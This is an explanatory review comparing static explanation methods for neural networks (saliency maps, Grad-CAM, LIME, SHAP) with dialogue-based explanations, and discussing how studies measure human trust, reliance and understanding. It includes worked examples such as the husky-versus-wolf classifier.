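# Saliency maps and LIME compared with dialogue-based explanations: effects on human trust and understanding

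## What is compared and how trust is measured

Saliency maps, LIME and dialogue-based explanations are ways of telling people why a neural network gave a particular answer. A saliency map or a LIME explanation is called static because it is a single fixed display. A dialogue-based explanation takes several turns, and the person's questions or choices affect what comes next. Researchers compare static and dialogue-based explanations by whether people trust the network more, understand it better, or make better decisions with its help. One of these outcomes can rise while another falls, and some studies have measured one but called it another, so definitions matter more here than usual.

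### The classifier and the fixed explanations

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, often with a probability. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad one to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier returned "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose, so it would label a husky in snow as a wolf.

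A post-hoc explanation is an account of such an answer, produced by a separate method after the model is built. Attribution methods are post-hoc methods that score each part of the input for its influence on the prediction. A saliency map (sometimes called an "attention map") shows these scores as a heat map over the photograph. For the misread husky, a good map would highlight the snow rather than the dog. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper, explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the network's answers on altered copies of the input. For a photograph, the copies have patches greyed out, and the person sees the few patches that carried the most weight. LIME also works on text, with words in place of patches.

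Neither display takes questions. Someone who wonders whether the same husky on grass would have come out right has to guess.

### What counts as dialogue

The word "dialogue" covers at least four arrangements in this literature, and they differ in who frames the questions and who composes the answers.

In the most restricted form of dialogue, people choose questions from a menu. In *X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019), participants looked at a blurred photograph and had to work out, for example, whether the person in it was walking or running. They picked questions from a list that the software had generated, such as where the left arm was, and each answer sharpened a circular patch of the picture. The software estimated what the participant had already taken in and used that estimate to choose the next patch.

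Scripted chat looks more like conversation. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI means explainable AI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave participants a loan-approval task and a chat window controlled with buttons and drop-down menus. Participants could choose from five kinds of query, each tied to one explanation method. One query asked which features of the applicant mattered most. Another asked for a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the applicant's profile that would flip the prediction. The script repeated until the participant had seen at least two different explanations and chose to stop.

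Researchers can also have a hidden human expert reply by chat to whatever the participant types. This lets them test conversational explanations without software that can hold a conversation, but it also means the results are about a knowledgeable human's replies.

Finally, a language model can run the chat. In a version that He and colleagues built on GPT-4, participants could type any question, and the model could call the same five explanation methods as tools. Because a language model writes each reply afresh, the reply can differ from what the explanation method computed. This risk hardly arises when a button fetches a chart.

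He and colleagues also tested a dashboard with the five methods behind tabs. It is interactive because users choose what to look at next, but there is no exchange of turns. This makes it a useful comparison, since the explanation methods stay the same and only their delivery changes. In *X-ToM*, by contrast, the menu came with a different kind of explanation from the saliency maps it was compared with, so any advantage could come from either the dialogue or the content.

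### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Much of this field distinguishes trust from reliance, following a 2004 paper on automation by Lee and See. As Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) report the distinction in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose, while reliance is what the person does. For example, someone might follow a bank adviser they don't trust because the advice still looks like the best option available, or trust an adviser in general but turn down a particular piece of advice.

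Reported trust is the attitude people state on a rating scale. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, asked participants to rate sentences such as "I think I can trust the AI" from one to seven. Satisfaction is a different rating, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. Their questionnaire asks whether an explanation is satisfying, has enough detail and seems complete. They tested whether the scale could separate good explanations from bad ones by having eight volunteers rate explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large gap that fell just short of the usual threshold for significance with so few people. The bad explanations were partly false, but they were also sparse and padded with irrelevant details,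 so the test doesn't show whether the scale would catch a false explanation that is fluent and sounds complete, which is the important question for neural networks.

Hoffman and colleagues define understanding as the quality of a person's mental model, or how closely the person's beliefs about how the system works match how it actually works. They warn that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so asking them whether they understand isn't an adequate measure.

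Trust, satisfaction, understanding and reliance can differ widely within one person. A participant might watch the husky classifier get nine photographs out of ten right, each with a crisp heat map, without looking closely at where the heat falls. This participant reports high trust and satisfaction but understands the classifier poorly, answering "the muzzle" when asked which part of the image it uses. Yet the participant breeds huskies and overrules the classifier every time it mistakes one for a wolf, so they show no over-reliance (accepting the model's advice when it is wrong). A second participant might understand the classifier well, seeing at once that it uses the snow, and report very little trust in it, but still rely on it heavily because they cannot tell the two animals apart and have nothing better to go on.

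Ribeiro and colleagues showed a bad image classifier to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing any explanation, 10 of them trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME explanations for the same photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Understanding rose and trust fell, which is the right outcome for a classifier this bad. If explanations were scored by how much trust they produced, this result would count as a failure. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) states that an explanation should raise trust only where the trust is justified.

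Ratings also predict behaviour only modestly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated with how often they agreed with its advice at r = .425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Stated reliance correlated at .26 with how often they used the AI's explanations in deciding. Frequent agreement can also include accepting wrong advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people follow the right advice and reject the wrong advice.

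Studies also use "trust" and "reliance" inconsistently. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which "trust" meant the rate at which people accepted the AI's recommendations. By the definitions above, that is reliance. Akula and colleagues use "reliance" to mean how accurately a person can predict the model's output, which doesn't involve acting on its advice.

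### Trust in the model and trust in the explanation

Asking people "Do you trust it?" doesn't specify what they would be trusting the system to do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep to a particular contract, and that this contract has to be explicit. Examples of such contracts are being accurate and treating applicants of different races alike.

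A model's overall accuracy does not show when a person can trust it. Their example is a classifier that is right half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than chance. If an explanation reveals that the classifier does well on one group of people and badly on another, a person can now trust it on the first group, even though the classifier itself has not improved. On this account, people need to know the pattern that separates the model's successes from its failures, and a single level of confidence cannot supply that.

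Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. For example, someone might trust a system because its screen looks expensive. The system may well be good, since the same budget paid for both, but this person's trust would stay the same if someone secretly made the model worse. They therefore propose measuring trust, changing the quality of the model, and measuring trust again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adds that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, as when its level matches the system's trustworthiness by coincidence.

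Users also have to trust the explanation method to be faithful, meaning that its explanations closely match what the model actually computes. A student who stops trusting the husky classifier because LIME highlights the snow is trusting LIME. If LIME had highlighted the wrong region, its explanation would give the student no good reason to distrust the classifier. A plausible map highlighting the dog's face could just as easily lead the student to trust a classifier that used the snow. A correct prediction can come with a wrong explanation, or the reverse, and Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that extends the measurement of reliance to cover such cases. Most trust questionnaires refer only to "the AI" or "the system", so a rating could reflect trust in either the model or its explanation.

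### Justified trust in numbers

Justified trust means expecting the model to succeed where it does succeed and to fail where it does fail. Akula and colleagues split it into two percentages. (The formula they actually computed works on graphs of detected body parts, but the idea is easier to see with whole images.)

Suppose a model is right on 80 images and wrong on 20, and a user predicts for each image whether the model will get it right. If the user expects success on 60 of the 80 and failure on 5 of the 20, justified positive trust is 60/80, or 75%, and justified negative trust is 5/20, or 25%. A user who always trusts the model scores 100% on justified positive trust and 0% on justified negative trust.

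The two percentages have to be read together. A user who scores 75% on the model's successes and 25% on its failures expected success on 60 of the 80 images the model got right and 15 of the 20 it got wrong, three in four of each. Guessing "success" at random three times in four would give the same scores on average. Whenever the two percentages add up to 100, the user's expectations don't distinguish the model's successes from its failures. A user who scored 75% on both would have learned something about when the model fails.

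Pooling everything into one score makes the problem worse because it can reward blind trust. If a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, a user who always trusts it predicts 80 outcomes correctly, while a user who recognizes 75% of its correct answers and 25% of its errors predicts only 65.

### Appropriate reliance

Justified trust concerns expectations. To find out whether people *act* well on advice, an experimenter needs to know what they would have done without it. If a person and a model both correctly say "husky", the experimenter can't tell from the final answer whether the person weighed the advice carefully or ignored it.

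Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for an answer before and after they see the advice. They compute two ratios from the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which people switched to the correct answer when they were initially wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which people kept their answer when they were initially right and the advice was wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and someone who judged all the advice correctly would score 1 on each.

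Raees and Papangelis set this scheme beside the older practice of looking only at the advice and the final answer:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Older scheme | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | outside the measure |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | outside the measure |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance (lowers RAIR) |
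| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance (raises RAIR) |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance (lowers RSR) |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance (raises RSR) |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | outside the measure |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | outside the measure |

The difference is clearest in the top row. The older scheme counts a person as over-reliant if they already thought the husky was a wolf and the classifier then said the same, even though the advice did not change their answer.

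Suppose a person sorts 20 photographs into huskies and wolves, and gets 12 right before seeing a classifier's advice. The classifier is right on 5 of the 8 photographs the person got wrong, and the person switches to its answer on 2 of those 5, so RAIR is 2/5, or 40%. The classifier is wrong on 4 of the 12 photographs the person got right, and the person keeps their own answer on 3 of those 4, so RSR is 3/4, or 75%. The person changes nothing where the two agreed, so the final score is 13 out of 20. A second person who starts with the same answers but copies the classifier every time has a RAIR of 100%, an RSR of 0%, and the same final score. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how differently the two people relied on the classifier. It was still the most common measure in the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, with 16 reporting accuracy, 10 reporting RAIR and 9 reporting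 RSR.

Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios in 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Half saw advice with LIME highlighting, and half saw the advice alone. RAIR was 38.9% with LIME and 29.6% without, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). RSR hardly differed, at 69.5% with LIME and 71.9% without. Reported trust did not differ, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, so a questionnaire alone would have shown no effect of the explanations.

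A practical weakness of the ratios is that they discard most of the data. He and colleagues gave each participant ten loan applications and an AI that was right on 70% of them. Because only three predictions were wrong, a participant's RSR depends on at most three decisions, and changing one of them shifts it by a third or more. This makes the ratios too imprecise to support claims about individuals, though they can still be useful when averaged over dozens of people.

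RAIR and RSR also don't show why someone did badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates loss from following the advice too much or too little overall from loss due to failing to tell good advice from bad. In its reanalysis of the hotel-review experiment, people who saw heat maps lost about as much from following the advice too much or too little as people who learned only the model's accuracy, but they lost more from failing to tell good advice from bad.

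### Two tests of understanding

One way to test whether people understand a model is to have them predict its output on new inputs. For example, someone who understands that a classifier associates snow with wolves will predict that it labels a husky in snow "wolf". If there are only two labels and the person knows the animal is a husky, predicting the label is the same as predicting whether the classifier will be wrong, but with a thousand labels, a person might predict an error without knowing which wrong label the classifier will give.

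Hoffman and colleagues recommend the prediction task as a quick way to learn about a person's mental model, provided people also state their confidence and explain their predictions. A correct prediction can rest on poor reasoning. They cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do, and another in which people ran a simulated factory process well with a limited or even mistaken idea of how it worked. Jacovi and colleagues think it is dangerous to rely on the prediction task alone, because success may depend on something incidental that holds only in the experiment.

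In the other test, people pick the better of two models from their explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two text classifiers to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One learned from raw newsgroup posts and relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". The other learned from a cleaned-up version of the posts. The first was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on ordinary web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Online workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations from both models side by side and said which would do better in the real world. They usually chose correctly with every explanation method tested, whereas anyone judging by newsgroup accuracy would have chosen the wrong model.

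Choosing between two classifiers is closer to a decision that people in industry have to make, but it is easier than it looks. Guessing succeeds half the time, and everybody already knows that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. A worker can therefore choose correctly without being able to predict how the better classifier would label the next web page.

He et al. instead compared the three features each participant thought most important with the ranking from SHAP, an attribution method. A high score shows that the participant agreed with SHAP, which indicates understanding of the model only to the extent that SHAP is faithful to the model.

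### Three views

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that attribution is useful because people who can see which parts of the input mattered can use what they already know to notice when a model is right for the wrong reasons. Akula and colleagues argue that explanation should be a dialogue, because people differ in what they want to know and what they have already understood, and no single display can account for those differences. He and colleagues became sceptical of both approaches after testing their own chat interfaces. They argue that either kind of explanation can lead people to follow the model more without getting any better at noticing when it is wrong.

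## The case for saliency maps and LIME

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples they set aside before training, but this accuracy can badly mislead them. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set in which patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the outcome the model had to predict. The held-out records had the same accidental correlation, so a model could score well by using the ID numbers and then fail on new patients. Someone who looked only at the records and the predictions would probably never notice the problem, but an explanation that listed "patient ID" among the reasons would make it obvious.

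The case for saliency maps and LIME is that they let people judge a model's reasons using knowledge that the training data don't contain. For example, if an explanation shows that sneezing and a headache counted towards a prediction of flu, and that the lack of fatigue counted against it, a doctor can judge whether those are good reasons.

Attribution also works on existing models, so nobody has to retrain the model or give up accuracy. The alternative is to use a model simple enough to read directly, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a linear model with five to ten features is unsuitable for text. LIME needs only the model's outputs, not access to its internals. The resulting explanations are short: a heat map, a few patches of a photograph, or half a dozen words.

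### The plain gradient

The simplest saliency map measures how much the score for a class would change if one pixel changed very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model for which this is easy to work out. In a linear model, the score S for an image I is

S(I) = w · I + b

where w holds one weight for each pixel and b is a constant. A pixel with a large weight matters a lot, whatever the image. A neural network isn't linear, but very close to one particular photograph I₀ it behaves roughly as if it were, and the weights are then the derivatives of the score:

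w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀

A colour photograph has red, green and blue values at every pixel, so each pixel gets three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and used the largest of the three as the pixel's brightness on the map. The software computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation used to adjust the network's weights during training.

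The network had learned from 1.2 million images labeled by class but not by object location. Simonyan and colleagues used its saliency maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, with an error rate of 46.4%. The winner, which had trained on object locations, had an error rate of 29.9%. Their own entry from the year before had also trained on locations, and its error rate was 50.0%. So the gradient carries information about where in the picture the evidence lies, at least for a network that mostly uses the object itself.

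A gradient measures sensitivity, though, not contribution. Suppose a classifier's wolf score rises with the amount of snow until a quarter of the picture is white, then stays flat. In a photograph that is half white, changing one snowy pixel doesn't change the score, so the gradient there is zero even though the snow determined the answer. Researchers call this saturation, and several later methods try to correct for it by comparing the image with a reference, such as a blank image.

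### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps also look speckled, with bright pixels scattered seemingly at random. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply at very small scales. They added a trace of random noise to a photograph in tiny steps. A person could not tell the first image from the last, and the network classified every image correctly, but the derivatives at a single pixel changed a great deal.

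Their remedy was to average the maps of many noisy copies:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is the ordinary gradient map, n is the number of copies, and each copy gets its own random noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that the maps looked best when the noise had a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. They saw little change beyond about 50 copies. The averaging also works with other gradient methods.

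Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps for comparison, so they inspected 200 random images and judged the maps by eye. They found SmoothGrad more visually coherent than the plain gradient, where coherence meant that the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. This standard is reasonable for a network that uses the object, but a faithful map would do badly by it for the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow.

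The drawing method affects what a saliency map shows. A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest, and unless the software caps them, the map can come out almost entirely black. Some methods multiply the derivatives by the pixel values, which gives a crisper picture. But if the software stores black as zero, the map can't highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the network used it.

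### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores regions of an image using patterns that the network has already detected. It was designed for image networks that contain many small pattern detectors. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears at each place in the image. Detectors in early layers respond to things like edges, and those in the last detector layer can respond to parts of objects.

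Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the map in two steps:

αₖ = average over all positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ

heat map = ReLU(Σ αₖ × Aₖ)

In these formulas, y is the score for the class, Aₖ is the k-th feature map, and αₖ is the weight of that feature map for the class. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains.

In a simplified example, the last layer has only two detectors, one for snow and one for muzzles, with weights of 0.6 and 0.1 for "wolf". At the bottom of the photograph, the snow detector outputs 5 and the muzzle detector outputs 0, so the heat there is 0.6 × 5 = 3. At the animal's face, the outputs are reversed and the heat is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the map is brighter over the snow. A real layer has hundreds of detectors, and the grid is coarse (14 by 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested),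 so the software stretches it to cover the photograph.

Because the weights are specific to one class, the map changes with the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer", whereas some sharper gradient methods give nearly the same picture for both. Selvaraju and colleagues also created Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse map by one of those sharper maps to show fine details, such as the cat's stripes, in the right place.

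### LIME, worked by hand

LIME uses no derivatives. It covers up parts of the input and records what happens to the answer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, describe the procedure for a photograph of a tree frog:

1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
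3. Run the network on every copy and record its probability for "tree frog".
4. Give each copy a weight that is higher the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's probability from which patches are visible.
6. Show the patches with the highest positive weights and grey out everything else.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

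where f(z) is the network's answer on an altered copy z, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which patches are visible in it. The proximity weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The last term, Ω, is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it as a hard limit: the explanation may use at most K patches or words. Their software first picks K of them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fits the weights of those K.

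Take the husky in the snow and divide the photograph into just two regions, the snow and the face. There are four possible copies, and suppose that the network gives these wolf scores:

| Snow | Face | Network's wolf score | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.9 |
| visible | grey | 0.8 | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 |
| grey | visible | 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| grey | grey | 0.1 | 0.1 |

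Revealing the snow adds 0.7 and revealing the face adds 0.1, whether or not the other region is visible. The fit therefore uses these values as the regions' weights, on top of a baseline of 0.1. If LIME can show only one region, it shows the snow.

The linear model fits all four points exactly here, so the proximity weights make no difference, but they matter when the regions interact. Suppose another network scores 0.9 when the snow and the face are both visible and 0.1 for every other copy. No linear model can reproduce that. If all copies count equally, the best fit gives each region 0.4 with a baseline of −0.1, and predicts 0.7 for the original photograph. If the original has a weight of 1, copies with one grey region a weight of 1/2, and the copy with two a weight of 1/3, each region gets 0.5 with a baseline of −0.2, and the prediction for the original rises to 0.8. The fit is now better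 near the original photograph and worse far from it, as intended. But a reader who sees "snow 0.5, face 0.5" can't tell that neither region raises the score on its own.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the network is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear explanation fits and showing the user the result. They also note that patches can't express every reason. A model might call a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, and greying out patches would not reveal that. LIME was also slow in 2016, taking about ten minutes to explain one answer from Google's Inception image network.

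When LIME's linear model fits the classifier well, anyone can check an explanation by deleting words and running the classifier again. The blog post *LIME* (2016) explains a classifier's correct prediction that a newsgroup message came from the atheism group. The classifier gave atheism a probability of 0.57, and the six words in the explanation included "Host", with a weight of 0.14, and "NNTP", with 0.12. Both come from the message's technical header. With the two words deleted, the linear model predicts 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. The classifier's actual probability was close to that, which confirmed that its original prediction was right for a bad reason.

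### SHAP

LIME's proximity weights are a matter of judgement, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a way to do without that judgement. Their method, SHAP, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Reveal the features one at a time, note how much the prediction changes when each one appears, and average over every possible order. With M features, the score of feature i is

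φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where S runs over every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in it, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that set comes before i. For the network that needs snow and a face together, snow adds nothing if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so it scores 0.4. The face also scores 0.4, and with the baseline of 0.1 the total is exactly 0.9, the network's real answer. LIME's version added up to 0.8.

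Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once: the scores add up to the prediction, absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also found the proximity weights that make a LIME-style regression return Shapley values. The proof assumes some way of representing a missing feature, and that choice can change the scores.

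"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" also reports two tests of SHAP on people. Thirty people divided credit between two symptoms, fever and cough, for a sickness score that was 5 with either one alone but only 2 with both. Another 52 people divided prize money among three men. Both groups' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods. The participants already knew the rules, so the results show that SHAP divides credit much as people do, but the tests didn't require anyone to learn how an unfamiliar model works.

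### Simulated users

Some of the best-looking results for LIME come from experiments without human participants. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, then wrote a program to simulate the user.

In one test of LIME on classifiers of reviews, a random quarter of the words were labeled untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. A simulated user had to identify these predictions from the explanations alone. With LIME, it distrusted a prediction if removing the untrustworthy words from LIME's linear model changed that model's output. The simulated user judged predictions more accurately with LIME than with any of the three other explanation methods, on both sets of reviews and for all four kinds of classifier.

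Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help a simulated user choose the better of two classifiers. They added ten meaningless features that correlated with one class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracy was within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%, so validation accuracy was no help in choosing. The simulated user marked any of the ten features that appeared in the explanations and chose the classifier that depended on them less. Across 800 runs, it found the better classifier more often with LIME than with a method that deletes words until the prediction changes.

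A simulated user knows in advance which features are suspect and never overlooks one. These tests therefore show that LIME's short lists contain enough information to find the fault, but not whether people would use that information.

### Real users

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people. The first used the two text classifiers described earlier, one of which relied on header words such as "Posting" and was worse on ordinary web pages. Online workers chose between the classifiers after seeing explanations for six messages, with at most six words highlighted in each. There were 100 workers for each of four combinations of explanation method and way of choosing the messages. In slides from November 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that 89% of choices were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

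People chose better when the software selected the messages with a procedure called submodular pick, as it did in half the combinations, than when it picked them at random. Submodular pick first works out which words carry the most weight across all the explanations, then repeatedly adds the message that covers the most important words not yet shown. People also chose better with LIME than with the word-deleting method. Users can learn little about a whole model from a heat map or word list for a single prediction, so someone has to decide which predictions they see, and a poor selection can hide the fault.

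The study by Ribeiro and colleagues had no group that chose without explanations. The closest comparison is an earlier study they cite, by Groce and colleagues, whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup collection and did not notice the serious problems in the data. Researchers had also missed these problems and had published classifiers that would not have worked elsewhere. This makes it more plausible that the explanations caused the result in the later study, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

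In the second experiment, people repaired the worse classifier. Ten online workers each saw explanations for ten messages, with ten words in each explanation, and marked the words the classifier should not use. The software then retrained one classifier per worker without those words. Five new workers cleaned each of the ten classifiers, which produced 50 classifiers, and another round produced 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, or about 22 seconds per explanation, which supports the claim that LIME explanations are quick to read. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen those pages and knew nothing about machine learning.

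With submodular pick, the workers removed about 200 words over three rounds. Each round displayed at most 100 different words, so they removed at least two-thirds of what they saw. They also largely agreed on what to remove, since 174 of the 200 words were each chosen by at least half of the workers. This is the strongest of the three experiments because it measures the repaired model's performance rather than people's opinions of it. But it has no comparison group that cleaned up the word list without LIME, and a person who knew that message headers were the problem could have deleted them all at once.

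In the third experiment, the husky test, trust in the bad classifier fell and more people mentioned the snow after seeing LIME explanations. The 27 participants first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. Eight answers were right, but the classifier labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". Participants said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the explanations and answered again. Three judges read the answers and decided by majority whether each person had mentioned snow or the background.

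Twelve people had already suspected the snow from the photographs alone. The same people answered twice, so some of the change could come from a second look or from the hint that something must be wrong. The test also had no good classifier, so a person who becomes suspicious of any network after seeing its explanation would look just as successful as a person who can tell a good network from a bad one. Such general suspicion is less likely because 25 of the 27 people correctly named the snow afterwards. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later version of the task, in which 242 participants had to predict the classifier's answers and one group saw no explanations.

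Selvaraju and colleagues ran a comparison closer to the text experiment. They showed 54 online workers maps from two image networks, one clearly more accurate, using only photographs that both had classified correctly. Workers rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring the more accurate one. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with the sharper gradient maps alone. Because both networks gave the same answers, workers must have used the maps to tell them apart. However, they did not have to say when either network would fail, and might have preferred the tidier map.

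In the LIME experiments with people, the researchers knew the fault beforehand. They had planted the one in the husky classifier. The newsgroup headers were a real quirk of the data, but Ribeiro and colleagues had already found it and designed the test around it. Both faults are easy to recognise without special knowledge once an explanation highlights them. By contrast, a doctor who sees a heat map over one corner of a lung may not be able to tell whether the network is using a sign of disease or an artefact of the scan.

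### Faults that nobody planted

Attribution has also helped researchers find faults they had not planted. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 photographs of each from an image search engine. It did well on other photographs from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set, a sign that something was wrong. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network was using faces and hairstyles, so the researchers checked the gender balance of the training photographs. They found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of photographs per class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy rose to 90%.

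*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recalls a well-known case from 2019, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. They also showed how to search many images at once by computing their maps and clustering them, so that images with the same odd pattern stand out. "Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner, and the name is now used for models that are right for the wrong reasons. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used related attribution methods to find such faults in models trained without labels. Few studies had looked for them there, even though many other systems build on these models.

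More recent work tries to spare people from reading thousands of heat maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful segments, such as sky or grass, and lists each segment's average saliency in a table that people can search for segments that should not matter. The method found shortcuts even when they appeared in only a small fraction of the images, so someone checking a handful of maps would probably miss them. However, some of those shortcuts were synthetic, and the test did not involve people using the method.

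*Feature salience* (2026) objects to the horse case, arguing that attribution methods highlight features because they are salient, whether or not they help with the task. On this view, the copyright tag in the heat map was only half of the evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues supplied the other half by establishing that the tag appeared with one class and not the other, since a tag that appeared equally often in both might also have been highlighted. A heat map would then be a source of suspicions to check against the data, as Selvaraju and colleagues did when they counted the men and women.

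There is also some evidence, though less, that attribution helps ordinary users notice an unfair model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared ways of visualizing each feature's influence in biased models. When the charts stated the model's output and the size and direction of each feature's effect, people's understanding of the model rose by 0.68 standard deviations, the bias they perceived in it rose by 0.22, and their trust in it fell by 0.26. Ribeiro and colleagues would hope for all three changes, but understanding rose about three times as much as perceived bias.

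## The case for explaining in dialogue

A heat map that highlights the snow under a misread husky raises further questions, such as whether the classifier makes this mistake with every husky or only with pale ones. The case for dialogue starts from follow-up questions like this and has four steps:

1. People explain things to each other in conversation.
2. Listeners differ in what they know and in what they want to find out.
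3. A fixed display cannot suit all of them.
4. An explainer should therefore take questions and adapt its answers to the person asking.

### How people explain things to each other

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences, because most AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. According to this literature, people usually want to know why one thing happened *rather than* another. They expect one or two causes, not a complete list. They also explain things as part of "a conversation or interaction", and fit what they say to what they think the listener already believes. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo goes further and treats explanation as a by-product of conversation, as Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) report in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*

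The right explanation for a classifier's answer depends on which alternative the person has in mind, and a single heat map for "wolf" doesn't show which alternative it applies to. Suppose the husky classifier could also answer "polar bear". The snow explains why it said "wolf" rather than "husky", but not why it said "wolf" rather than "polar bear", because polar bears stand in snow too. The grey fur may explain that choice.

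People ask software to explain its suggestions when they can. *Beyond one-shot explanations* (Mindlin, Beer and colleagues, 2025), a review of dialogue-based systems, describes an experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues with planning software. The 35 participants could ask why the software had suggested its plan, or why it had not preferred theirs. Thirty-two asked for explanations, and 62% asked the second, contrastive question.

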